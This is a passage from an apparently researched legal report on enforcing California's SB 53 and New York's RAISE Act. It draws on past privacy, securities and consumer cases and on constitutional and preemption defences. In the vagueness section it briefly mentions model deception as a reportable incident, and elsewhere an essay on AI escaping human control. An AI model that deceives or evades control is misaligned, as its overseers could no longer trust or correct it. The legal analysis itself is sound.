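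Consumers can also notice some privacy violations themselves. Someone who cannot find an opt-out can report it to the state, and a politician can easily explain the problem to voters. The public does not use a developer's internal risk summary, and most people would not know if it were missing. Unless an employee or watchdog complains, a breach of that kind may attract little attention until an accident happens.

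### A forecast for SB 53

If SB 53 followed the CCPA's timetable exactly, its first settlement would come in late February 2028. The lack of a right to cure and the probable one-year deadline suggest an earlier case, but the student-privacy law shows that there may be none for years. A first public SB 53 claim by the end of 2028 seems more likely than not, though one statute's history is weak evidence for a date.

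The privacy record more strongly supports a forecast of how many cases California will bring. Even if the state gives frontier AI a higher priority than it gave privacy, it will probably average no more than one SB 53 case a year, because the attorney general's office has many other laws to enforce and few companies are subject to the penalty.

In an ordinary case over a missing or misleading document, a negotiated settlement is much more likely than a trial, since all nine CCPA cases ended in one. The penalty would probably be below $3 million, because such a breach creates only a few violations. The first case is less certain to concern something visible on a developer's website. Privacy investigators had thousands of broken opt-outs to choose from, but the large AI developers may publish what the law requires.

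The CCPA cases are least useful for predicting what happens after a serious AI accident. None of the nine involved immediate danger to the public, so the office had little reason to seek an urgent court order. After another attack like the one on Hugging Face, Bonta's suit against OpenAI would be a better precedent, particularly if the developer again published most of the evidence itself.

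## What New York's technology cases show about priorities and pace

New York has no general privacy statute like the CCPA, so its attorney general has used securities law, data-security law, general consumer law and a federal children's privacy law, depending on the case. As a result, no single series of settlements shows how her office enforces a technology law.

| Case | What prompted it | Time taken | Main legal basis | Partners | Amount |
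|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Complaint by 22 advocacy groups, April 2018 | 17 months | Federal children's privacy law | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | $170 million, of which $34 million to New York |
| Bitfinex and Tether | Suspected false claims about dollar reserves | About two years, to February 2021 | Martin Act (securities fraud) | None | $18.5 million |
| GEICO and Travelers | Data thefts from November 2020 | Four years | Executive Law, General Business Law and DFS cybersecurity rules | DFS | $11.3 million |
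| 23andMe | Breach that the company announced in October 2023 | More than two years, to 2026 | State data-security and consumer laws | 42 other attorneys general | $18 million, of which about $705,000 to New York |
| TikTok | Concern about teenagers' mental health | Filed October 2024, still pending | Section 63(12) and General Business Law sections 349 and 350 | 13 other attorneys general | Seeks profits and $5,000 per violation |
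| Instacart | Published study of its pricing tests | Demand sent January 2026, no public outcome | Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | None | Up to $1,000 per violation |

The periods for YouTube and Tether run from the start of an investigation, while those for the two data-breach cases run from the theft or its announcement, which makes the breach cases look somewhat slower.

### Insurers and the Department of Financial Services

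The GEICO and Travelers case matters most for the RAISE Act because both involve the attorney general and the Department of Financial Services. Hackers stole driver's licence numbers through the insurers' online quotation systems. SC Media reports that the thefts affected 116,000 New Yorkers at GEICO, which paid $9.75 million, and 4,000 at Travelers, which paid $1.55 million. Criminals later used the GEICO data to claim unemployment benefits, according to Hunton's *NY AG and NYDFS Announce $11.3 Million Data Breach Settlement*.

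DFS found that both companies had broken its cybersecurity regulation (Bond, Schoeneck & King, *Insurance Companies Face $11.3 Million in Fines Due to Cybersecurity Failures*, 2024). Attorney General James instead relied on general state statutes and settled through assurances of discontinuance, in which a company promises to stop a practice without a court judgment.

The two offices used that case again in October 2025, when they settled with eight more car insurers over similar thefts. Those thefts had exposed the data of more than 825,000 residents, according to CollisionWeek's *NY Attorney General Secures $14.2 Million From Eight Insurers Over Data Breaches* (2025). The attorney general's settlements came to $14.2 million, and Orrick's *New York secures over $19 million in settlements from auto insurers* (2025) puts the total for both offices at more than $19 million.

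DFS knew about the attacks early and had notified GEICO of them, yet the settlement came four years after the first theft. Companies that DFS regulates already have to report many cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, the same period that the RAISE Act sets, but fast reporting evidently does not lead to fast cases. If a RAISE Act case took as long as GEICO's, the probable three-year limit on penalties would expire a year before the settlement, so James would need an agreement to suspend the deadline or a claim under Section 63(12), which has a longer one.

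The RAISE Act also gives DFS less power than it had over GEICO. The department could penalise an insurer under its own regulation, with or without the attorney general. Its new AI office, DIGIT, can fine a developer only over registration. If DIGIT receives a late incident report or a risk summary that looks false, it has to persuade the attorney general to sue.

The breach settlements are little help in predicting penalties because the amounts per affected New Yorker varied widely. GEICO paid the two offices a total of about $84 per person, Travelers about $388, and the eight later insurers about $23. New York's share of the 23andMe settlement was $2.31 for each of its 305,245 affected residents. 23andMe, a genetic-testing company, had gone bankrupt, and New York shared the settlement with 42 other states and territories, according to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James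 Secures $18 Million From 23andMe*.

### Tether's false assurances

The best New York precedent for the RAISE Act's ban on false statements is the case of Tether, which issues a cryptocurrency meant to be worth one dollar. Tether told customers that it held a dollar for every coin. The state alleged that this was untrue at times between March 2017 and February 2019, according to ACAMS's *New York Settlement Outlines Cryptocurrency's Early Banking Odyssey*. Customers could not check the claim because only Tether and its affiliated exchange, Bitfinex, could see the accounts. The public is in much the same position when an AI developer says its safeguards held during internal testing.

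Bitfinex and Tether fought an investigative subpoena for much of the two years, in litigation that Hunton's *New York Attorney General Announces Settlement with Bitfinex* describes as protracted. James had issued the subpoena under the Martin Act, New York's securities-fraud law, which gives her unusually strong powers to investigate before suing. The companies paid $18.5 million without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to stop trading with New Yorkers.

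Bitfinex and Tether also had to send the state a quarterly account of Tether's reserves for two years, BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported. Tether offered to publish it too, according to The Block's *Bitfinex, Tether settle with New York's Attorney General for $18.5 million*. The settlement therefore addressed the original problem, that outsiders could not verify Tether's claim about its reserves, as well as the past falsehoods.

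James would struggle to obtain as much money under the RAISE Act. Even if the $3 million cap applies to every violation after the first, she would have to prove seven violations, all of the greatest severity, to reach $18.5 million. She would have good reason to add a claim under another statute. The Martin Act might be available if a developer repeated a false safety claim while selling shares to New York investors.

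### YouTube's quick settlement and TikTok's slow lawsuit

The YouTube case was the fastest of the four that have ended. According to Willkie's *YouTube settles COPPA complaint for $170 million* (2019), 22 privacy and consumer groups asked the FTC in April 2018 to investigate YouTube for collecting children's data without parental consent. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law that state attorneys general can also enforce, prohibits such collection.

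YouTube broke the law only if it knew that it was collecting data from viewers of channels aimed at children. Google had promoted YouTube's popularity with children in sales presentations to toy companies, which helped the government's case. Hunton's *FTC and Google Reach $170 Million Settlement over Children's Privacy on YouTube* notes that the FTC commissioners approved the settlement by only three votes to two. A specific duty and a damaging company document can make for a quick case, even against a very large company. An attorney general would have both if a developer had promised a safety test and its own records showed that it skipped the test.

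The case against TikTok has moved much more slowly. James and 13 other attorneys general sued in October 2024, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *TikTok's Motion to Dismiss Denied by NY State Court* (2025). James alleges that features such as autoplay, push notifications and beauty filters harm teenagers, and that TikTok misled the public about their safety. In May 2025 Justice Anar Rathod Patel let all of James's claims proceed. But Mealey's *Justice Denies TikTok Motion To Dismiss In New York Suit* (2025) reports that the judge struck allegations about TikTok's compliance with COPPA and its relationship with the Chinese government.

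The parties then argued about documents. James asked for financial and board records in July 2025, and TikTok twice rejected her requests outright. In March 2026, more than 16 months after the suit began, Patel ordered the companies to produce most of the material. She explained in the New York Supreme Court's *People v TikTok Inc* (2026) that board papers could show what the companies knew about the platform's addictive features. She found it "entirely confounding" that the companies had called a search of the parent company's board records futile without collecting any.

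Her reasoning on the financial records also matters for AI developers. Under New York's consumer laws, a judge setting a penalty may consider the defendant's ability to pay and whether the penalty would cancel its profit from the violation. Revenue and cost figures are therefore relevant evidence. A RAISE Act penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so a developer sued under that act alone could resist handing over its accounts, except for records that show whether it meets the revenue threshold.

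TikTok has also appealed, arguing that New York has no standing to bring what amounts to a product-liability case on behalf of individual users. *NY Panel Skeptical Of TikTok Bid To Ax AG's Addiction Suit* (Runyeon, 2026) reports that the appeal judges sounded doubtful about TikTok's position at the hearing on 8 April 2026. They may have ruled since.

### The special proceeding under Section 63(12)

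James can sometimes avoid years of ordinary litigation. Section 63(12) lets her apply to a court on five days' notice, and she can use a special proceeding, a shortened form of lawsuit. She files a petition with sworn statements and documents attached, and the company answers with its own. The judge decides the case on those papers unless they reveal a factual dispute that needs a trial.

Each side needs the judge's permission to demand most kinds of evidence from the other. This favours the attorney general, who can subpoena documents and testimony before she files. The company has had no equivalent opportunity to question the state's witnesses.

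If a developer released one model in March 2027 and another in June, both without transparency reports, the release dates and missing reports would prove most of the case, and a judge could decide it without hearing witnesses. If James instead alleged that a risk summary was misleading, and each side's expert read the same test logs differently, that issue would go to trial because a judge cannot choose between two credible experts from written submissions alone. The judge could also convert the whole case into an ordinary lawsuit.

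The case against Trump University, a business that sold property-investment courses, contained both kinds of issue. New York's attorney general brought it as a special proceeding in August 2013. In 2014 the judge found Donald Trump liable for running the school without a licence, which the documents could establish, but left for trial whether the school had defrauded students. The parties settled in November 2016, more than three years after the case began, even though a special proceeding is meant to be fast.

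The RAISE Act provides for "a civil action" and does not itself authorise a special proceeding. To use one, James would have to bring the case under Section 63(12) and show repeated or persistent illegality or fraud. She could probably ask for the RAISE Act penalty in the same petition, because "action" includes a special proceeding under New York's rules of civil procedure, but no court has decided the point.

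### How long a new technology law takes to reach enforcement

The Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act will have taken 31 months to come into force. It restricts algorithmic feeds and night-time notifications for users under 18 unless a parent consents.

| Stage | Date | Months since signing |
|---|---|---|
| Governor Hochul signs the act | June 2024 | 0 |
| Attorney general proposes rules | September 2025 | 15 |
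| Public comment closes | 1 December 2025 | 17 |
| Attorney general announces final rules | 28 July 2026 | 25 |
| Act takes effect | 25 January 2027 | 31 |

Much of the delay came from the act's design. Legislators left the attorney general to decide how platforms should check a user's age, and the act takes effect 180 days after she publishes the final rules. Her office spent 15 months on the first draft, then finished the rules less than eight months after the comment period ended. Engadget's *New York details its plans for online age verification rules* (2025) had reported that the office had a year to finish them.

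The resulting rules set out in detail how to judge whether an age check is accurate, reliable and protective of privacy, according to ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026). Platforms must also keep their test results for ten years, according to PRIVO's *New York's SAFE for Kids Act* (2026). The RAISE Act has no similar requirements for safety tests.

The RAISE Act should avoid this delay because developers' main duties apply from a fixed date, whether or not DIGIT has made any rules.

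New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act is a better guide to how soon James might act. It requires companies to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, and it took effect on 10 November 2025. Soon afterwards, Consumer Reports and two other groups published a study of Instacart, a grocery-delivery company whose AI-driven price experiments could charge some shoppers up to 23 per cent more. On 8 January 2026, 59 days after the law took effect, James announced that she had demanded the company's records.

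New York's attorney general gave Instacart three weeks to hand over records of its pricing tests and the screens that shoppers saw, according to Subscription Insider's *NY AG Demands Instacart Document "Price Experiments"* (2026). She might similarly ask an AI developer for the results of an experiment and what it told the public about the experiment. Instacart told Reuters that it fully complied with the law (Godoy, 2026). No settlement or lawsuit appears to have followed in the next eleven months, so a fast demand for records is a poor guide to when a case will end.

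### AI companies have mostly received letters

In December 2025 James and 41 other attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. The New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James and Bipartisan Coalition Urge Big Tech Companies* lists the chatbot safeguards they wanted. The next month she and 34 others wrote to xAI about sexualised images made with Grok. New York was not among the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 over harm from ChatGPT, according to Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026).

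Cease-and-desist letters sometimes work. In 2025 the office used them to effectively shut down 26 online "sweepstakes casinos" in New York, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York Attorney General Enforcement and Policy Update* (2026). But a developer that believes its framework complies with the RAISE Act is more likely to contest a letter than a small gambling site, which has little reason to fight for a business that the state considers illegal.

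James may be keener to use the RAISE Act than her record on AI suggests. Her office directly supported the drafting of the act, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*, and the new ASSET Unit will enforce it. The unit will also have to handle a new law on chatbots and children. Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, while Crowell & Moring give June 2027 for its ban on unsafe features. Either date would add to the unit's work in the RAISE Act's first year.

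### What to expect from the RAISE Act's first years

Nearly all these cases followed something outsiders already knew about, such as a breach, a complaint or a published study. Tether is the main exception, because the crucial facts were in private accounts. If the pattern holds, the first RAISE Act inquiry will concern an incident already in the news, and James will ask why the developer reported it late or not at all. A letter or document demand could follow within weeks.

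A result would take much longer. The four finished cases lasted from 17 months to four years. At that pace, a breach in early 2027 would most likely lead to a settlement in 2029, though mid-2028 is possible if the developer's own documents answer the main question. Four cases are a small sample, and none involved a duty to report to the state about AI.

James would probably not work alone, since she had partners in four of the six cases. DFS is the obvious partner because it will hold the developer's reports. Partners share the work but can also reduce New York's control and its share of the money. New York received 20 per cent of the YouTube settlement and about 4 per cent of the 23andMe settlement.

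New York's attorney general tends to prefer broad statutes, but she doesn't always rely on them. She used them against TikTok, which she wants to give up profits and change its product, but relied on narrower laws against YouTube and Instacart. She is therefore likely to bring a RAISE Act claim alongside claims under Section 63(12) and Section 349 if a developer's conduct was dangerous or misled customers. If a developer only failed to make a required filing, the RAISE Act may be the only law that applies.

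That kind of failure could also prove the forecast wrong. If a developer failed to send its first two quarterly risk summaries, due in April and July 2027, and DIGIT referred the matter at once, James could file a special proceeding before the end of the year without a public incident or an AI expert. But an agency that deals with the same few developers every quarter may prefer to call and ask for the document. The public might then never hear of the breach, and the RAISE Act could go years without a penalty even though DFS was using it every week.

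After a severe accident, James could sue much sooner under New York's consumer laws, as California did under its own after the Hugging Face attack. The RAISE Act might then play as small a part in her case as SB 53 appears to play in California's.

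## Constitutional and federal preemption defences

A developer could admit that it never sent the state a risk summary but argue that the state had no right to demand one. It might claim that the law compels speech, burdens interstate commerce, is too vague to follow, or is preempted by federal law. No penalty judgment under SB 53 or the RAISE Act has addressed these defences, so rulings on other disclosure laws are the best guides.

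### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel a company's speech as well as its power to restrict it. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the strictness of the limit depends on the kind of speech. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that dictate what someone must say. The state must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets intermediate scrutiny, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary. The test that is easiest for a state to meet comes from the Supreme Court's 1985 *Zauderer* decision and applies to commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial.

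A developer would start with the Ninth Circuit's decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law, AB 587, required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, disinformation and other categories of content. A company that left out required information could owe up to $15,000 per violation per day. The trial judge treated the reports as factual disclosures and refused to block the requirement. The appeals court reversed, holding that the reports were not commercial speech because they would reveal a company's opinions on contentious subjects. California did not argue that the law could survive strict scrutiny.

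The court also rejected two arguments that California might want to use for SB 53. The first was that AB 587 did not require companies to adopt a policy on hate speech, only to disclose any policy they had. The court thought this did not change the nature of the speech. The second was that a disclosure is commercial speech if customers might find it useful. The court reasoned that a state could then make a company reveal its managers' political affiliations.

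California's best reply is that SB 53 concerns product safety rather than a company's politics. The Ninth Circuit accepted that a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies may be commercial speech. It did not rule on the parts of AB 587 that required companies to disclose their terms and describe how they enforced them but named no categories of content. A developer's account of how it protects model weights resembles those disclosures more than it resembles an opinion on hate speech. SB 53 also does not require developers to call their models dangerous, and a developer whose tests found little risk can report that.

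### The climate ruling of November 2026

In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided on 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit considered two California climate laws that resemble SB 53 more closely than AB 587 does. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change.

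The Ninth Circuit let California require a company to report its own emissions and those from the energy it buys under SB 253. The court treated these figures as commercial speech because they are facts about the company's operations that matter to investors, and it found that the requirement probably passed intermediate scrutiny. The judges credited studies showing that emissions fell by about 7 to 8 per cent under mandatory reporting, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). California has no comparable evidence yet that SB 53 makes AI safer.

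SB 261 fared worse. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the judges objected to making companies predict future legislation, lawsuits and reputational damage. Companies would also have to make value judgments on a politically contested subject within a framework set by the state. The court applied strict scrutiny and held that the law probably failed it, because California could have encouraged voluntary disclosure or regulated emissions directly.

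SB 53 requires developers to summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments, which involve predicting whether a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, using the state's definition of a catastrophe. A developer could cite *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) against this requirement. There, the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement that online businesses report the risks their products posed to children, because it made the businesses give opinions on harmful content.

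California could answer that an AI developer is describing its own product, whereas SB 261 required companies to report how outside events might affect their finances. Much of a risk summary consists of test results, which are facts about the past. Preventing mass deaths is also a stronger interest than informing investors. But the state would still have to show narrow tailoring. Following the court's remark about regulating emissions directly, a judge could hold that California should have restricted dangerous models instead of making developers write about them, although Governor Newsom vetoed the state's broader bill, SB 1047.

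The strength of a compelled-speech defence therefore depends on the breach.

| Alleged breach | Closest ruling | Risk to the state's case |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report omits the release date or intended uses | Emissions figures in *Sanchez* | Low |
| Unreported incident | Emissions figures in *Sanchez* | Low |
| False claim that a test took place | *Kasky v. Nike* | Low |
| Skipped test that the framework promised | None close; the penalty is mainly for conduct | Low to moderate |
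| Framework omits a required subject | *X Corp. v. Bonta* | Moderate |
| Missing summary of a risk assessment | SB 261 in *Sanchez*, and *NetChoice v. Bonta* | High |

Confidentiality may help California defend the internal-use summaries, because a private filing does not make a developer express a view to the public. Governments also routinely require filings such as tax returns and accident reports. But a summary about an unreleased model has no obvious connection to a sale, so it is harder to classify as commercial speech.

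False statements are easier to penalise because the developer chose to make them. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court let a Californian sue Nike over press releases and letters defending conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court treated these as commercial speech because a seller was making factual claims about its own business to potential customers. A false claim in a system card fits that description. A chief executive's essay on whether AI could escape human control might not, although SB 53's ban on false statements also applies outside marketing. An attorney general who could sue over either would do better to sue over the system card.

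*Sanchez* was a preliminary ruling and may not last. Judge Mark Bennett, who dissented in part, would have blocked all of SB 253. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* summarises his view that emissions figures do not become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful. If a larger panel or the Supreme Court agreed, even SB 53's factual disclosure duties would be harder to defend. The deadline to request a rehearing was 23 November.

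### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

In one pending case that concerns AI directly, xAI sued Bonta to block California's AB 2013. Since January 2026, that law has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, approximate size and copyright status.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law, which xAI had challenged. In a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he treated the summaries the law requires as commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use xAI's model or a competitor's. He applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the *Zauderer* test, because the Supreme Court has used that test only for misleading advertising. Sokhansanj and Arnold note he also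 warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning later.

xAI argued too that the law took its trade secrets without compensation. Bernal found this too abstract, since the company had not shown how its datasets differed from those of its competitors, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. The argument would be weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets.

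The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position and cited recent rulings in favour of disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* describes a brief urging the court to give governments substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products. A win for California would make SB 53's factual duties easier to defend, but it would not settle the status of risk assessments, because the case concerns training-data summaries, which describe what a developer has already done.

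Ninth Circuit decisions do not bind courts in New York, where the closest ruling favours the state. In October 2025, Judge Jed Rakoff applied the *Zauderer* test and dismissed retailers' challenge to the Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, the law behind James's demand to Instacart. James may therefore be in a better position than Bonta, though a one-line notice about a price is much simpler than an assessment of catastrophic risk.

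### Burdens on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against such commerce or burden it excessively. A developer could argue that California's law in effect governs how engineers in Texas test a model, or that different rules in every state would make it impractical to do business nationally.

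*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) makes a dormant Commerce Clause challenge to SB 53 difficult. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens, although farms in other states produced nearly all the pork that Californians ate. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the producers' lawsuit. It rejected the argument that a state law is invalid merely because it has large effects elsewhere, and the producers had not claimed that California favoured its own farmers. SB 53 treats all large developers alike, and several of the largest are Californian, so it hardly looks protectionist.

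The pork decision did leave room for a claim that a law's burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. A frontier developer would struggle to prove this about SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because the two laws use nearly identical definitions and require frameworks on the same ten subjects. A company that reports an ordinary incident within New York's 72 hours should also meet California's 15-day deadline, and both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent dangers. Mondaq's *District Court Rejects First Amendment Challenge To California Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the trial court in the climate litigation dismissed, at an early stage, the claim that California was regulating beyond its borders.

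### Vagueness

Due process requires a law to be clear enough for people to know what it forbids. Courts tolerate more vagueness in civil rules for businesses than in criminal laws, but less if a law restricts speech.

A developer's objection that SB 53 does not define a "materially" false statement would be weak, because judges have applied the word in securities and consumer cases for decades.

The phrase "compliant document" gives a developer a stronger vagueness argument. It causes no difficulty for the basic transparency report, since anyone can check whether the report gives a release date. But a developer that wrote three sentences on each of the framework's ten subjects could argue that the law gave it no notice that it had to write more. A judge would probably interpret the duty narrowly, so that a short framework complied, which would defeat the attorney general's claim but leave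 the penalty clause in force.

Developers may have a stronger vagueness defence against the incident-reporting requirement. A model's deception is reportable only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", and competent engineers could disagree about whether a particular event meets that standard. The good-faith exception for statements does not cover a failure to report, but a judge could set a small penalty for an honest mistake.

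California courts have been reluctant to dismiss consumer cases because a law's wording is unclear. In 2019 an appeals court let false-advertising claims against J.C. Penney and other retailers proceed, although the retailers argued that "prevailing market price" was too vague to apply to online shops. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that xAI's suit includes a claim under the Fourteenth Amendment, the usual basis for a vagueness challenge to a state law. Judge Bernal did not grant xAI an injunction on that claim.

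### The executive order and the AI Litigation Task Force

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. The order only instructs federal officials, so it does not itself displace SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Preemption requires a federal statute, or a rule that an agency has made under a power Congress gave it. A developer that cited the order in court would still have to identify a federal statute or rule that conflicted with the state law.

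Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, made the same objection, saying that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The order also told the Commerce Department to restrict some federal broadband money for states with onerous AI laws. The restriction might persuade a legislature to repeal a law, but it gives a developer no defence in the meantime.

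The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could try to preempt state AI laws by issuing a rule. In September 2025, it asked whether such laws were obstructing telecommunications services. California Attorney General Rob Bonta and other attorneys general replied that the FCC has no authority over information services such as AI, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

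The Justice Department set up its AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026 to bring the lawsuits the order called for. The Commerce Department was supposed to evaluate state laws within 90 days and refer suitable targets. That evaluation and the FCC's work were still stalled in May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. It is unconfirmed whether the task force has since sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so a lawyer should check the federal dockets. If it did sue, the attorney general could continue enforcement until a judge issued an injunction. Without a conflicting federal statute, the Justice Department would need constitutional arguments much like those a developer could make.

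### Federal bills after the midterm elections

Congress can displace state law, but it has repeatedly failed to agree on how to do so for AI.

| Proposal | Effect on state enforcement | Role for state attorneys general | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban, May 2025 | Would have stopped states enforcing AI laws | None under those laws | Removed from the budget bill in July 2025 |
| Defence bill provision, November 2025 | Would have displaced state laws on AI risks | Unclear | Left out of the final bill |
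| AI LEAD Act, September 2025 | Would create a federal product-liability claim for AI | Could sue under the federal law | Introduced |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, June 2026 | Would freeze state regulation of AI development for three years | Unclear for development; states could still regulate use | Discussion draft |

The Senate rejected a broad preemption proposal by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). The proposed ban would have been especially damaging because it focused on enforcement, so it could have stopped a lawsuit over a breach that had already happened.

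The June 2026 draft, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, poses the more realistic threat to SB 53. It would impose similar federal duties, with the same $500 million revenue threshold and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. Developers would also have to hire independent auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Federal penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. A ten-day framework breach could therefore cost $10 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53 if a court counted it as a single violation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group still thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

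A federal freeze on state AI development rules would probably cover most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since they govern how companies assess and manage their own models. A consumer-protection claim about false advertising would have a better chance of surviving. The freeze could block part of Bonta's suit against OpenAI, because he is asking a judge to change how the company tests models. Congress could also replace the state rules with federal ones and let state attorneys general enforce them, as it did with children's online privacy.

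The midterm elections of November 2026 made a ban on state enforcement with no federal duties attached less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, and describes the party's plans for AI as still unclear. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to advance, so neither party can settle the matter alone. A compromise combining preemption with strict federal duties remains possible, particularly since a Democrat co-wrote the June draft.

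Congress appears to have enacted none of these proposals by early December. It could still include preemption in a year-end bill, but any bill it does not pass will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

### SB 53's own federal exceptions

SB 53 provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. This clause adds little to the defence a developer already has under the Constitution, but it confirms that the rest of the act should remain in force.

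The exception for federal contracts could matter more. According to the text in AGORA, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. If the Defense Department prohibited a developer from disclosing anything about a classified model, the developer could cite that term as a defence for not filing an incident report. "Strictly" suggests that complying with both must be impossible, so a general promise of confidentiality with an exception for legal duties would not be enough. But the contract need not predate SB 53, so a federal agency that disliked the act could weaken it by agreeing to broad secrecy terms with the developers it buys from.

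A federal reporting standard could provide a narrower defence. California's Office of Emergency Services would first have to adopt a regulation designating the standard, and the developer would have to declare, before being sued, that it intended to follow it. Compliance would protect the developer against a claim under SB 53's incident-reporting section, but not against a claim that it made a false statement or failed to follow its own framework.

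### Which defences could end a penalty case

A compelled-speech defence is the most serious threat to a penalty case filed under current law, especially one about a missing risk assessment. Even if the defence succeeded, it might not invalidate the whole act, because SB 53 has a severability clause, which in California normally means that courts keep the valid parts of a law. The attorney general could still pursue a developer for failing to report an incident, and could avoid much of the dispute by bringing that case instead.

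The commerce and vagueness arguments are more likely to cause delay. A developer could raise them at the start of a case, lose, and raise them again on appeal. The developer cannot normally move the state's lawsuit to federal court just because its defence relies on federal law, and California judges may disagree with the Ninth Circuit on a federal question. A developer that wants to rely on *X Corp.* or *Sanchez* therefore has reason to sue in federal court before the state files, since federal judges usually decline to intervene once a state enforcement case is under way.

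Such a challenge can take a long time. X sued over AB 587 in September 2023 and won its appeal a year later. California's Code of Civil Procedure pauses the deadline for suing while an injunction prevents a lawsuit, but a pending challenge alone does not. An attorney general facing the probable one-year limit under SB 53 should therefore file the penalty case without waiting for the federal court to rule.

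A federal ban on enforcement would be more damaging than any of these arguments, because it could end even a case the state was winning. While Congress is considering one, a developer has an extra reason to prolong litigation.

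## Settlement terms and how they are enforced

A state that settles avoids a ruling on whether SB 53 or the RAISE Act compels speech. The developer avoids years of document demands and a possible court finding that it lied. Such a finding could cost the developer more than the penalty, because other plaintiffs may be able to use it in their own lawsuits. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the US Supreme Court let shareholders suing a company rely on facts that the federal securities regulator had already proved against it. OpenAI faces lawsuits from several states and nonprofits, so it has good reason to keep any of them from reaching judgment.

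In a settlement, the developer can also agree to run a missing test, correct a document and let an outsider check its work, whereas a victory under SB 53's penalty section would bring the state only money.

### Four kinds of settlement

| Instrument | Who approves it | Is it public? | Does the company admit anything? | How long it lasts | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California complaint filed with a stipulated judgment | A judge | Yes | Usually not | Bans are often permanent; reporting duties usually end after a few years | Contempt, or up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of a UCL injunction |
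| New York assurance of discontinuance | The attorney general | Usually | Usually not | As agreed | A new lawsuit, in which the breach is initial proof of illegality |
| Consent decree after litigation | A judge | Yes | Negotiable | As agreed, unless a judge changes it | Contempt, plus any penalty written into the decree |
| Agreement without a lawsuit | The parties | If they publish it or someone obtains it through a records request | Usually not | As agreed | A lawsuit to enforce the agreement |

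In California, the attorney general can file a complaint and a proposed stipulated judgment together, so the case may begin and end within days. The judge holds no trial, but the California Supreme Court held in *California State Automobile Association v. Superior Court* (1990) that a judge may reject a stipulated judgment that conflicts with public policy or misstates the law.

Once the judge signs the settlement, the company's promises become a court order. Under section 17207 of the Business and Professions Code, each day of a continuing, intentional violation counts as a separate violation. A developer that deliberately left a false passage online for 100 days after the deadline for correcting it could owe $600,000. Section 17207 covers only UCL injunctions, so an attorney general who settles an SB 53 case should add a UCL claim to the complaint.

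Contempt is a difficult way to enforce a settlement because California courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt before they punish it, and the order must be clear. A promise to run a named test before each release would therefore be much easier to enforce than a promise to "maintain reasonable safeguards."

An assurance of discontinuance under section 63(15) of New York's Executive Law is a settlement made without a judge. If the company breaks it, proof of the breach is prima facie proof that the company violated the underlying law, so the state wins unless the company rebuts that proof.

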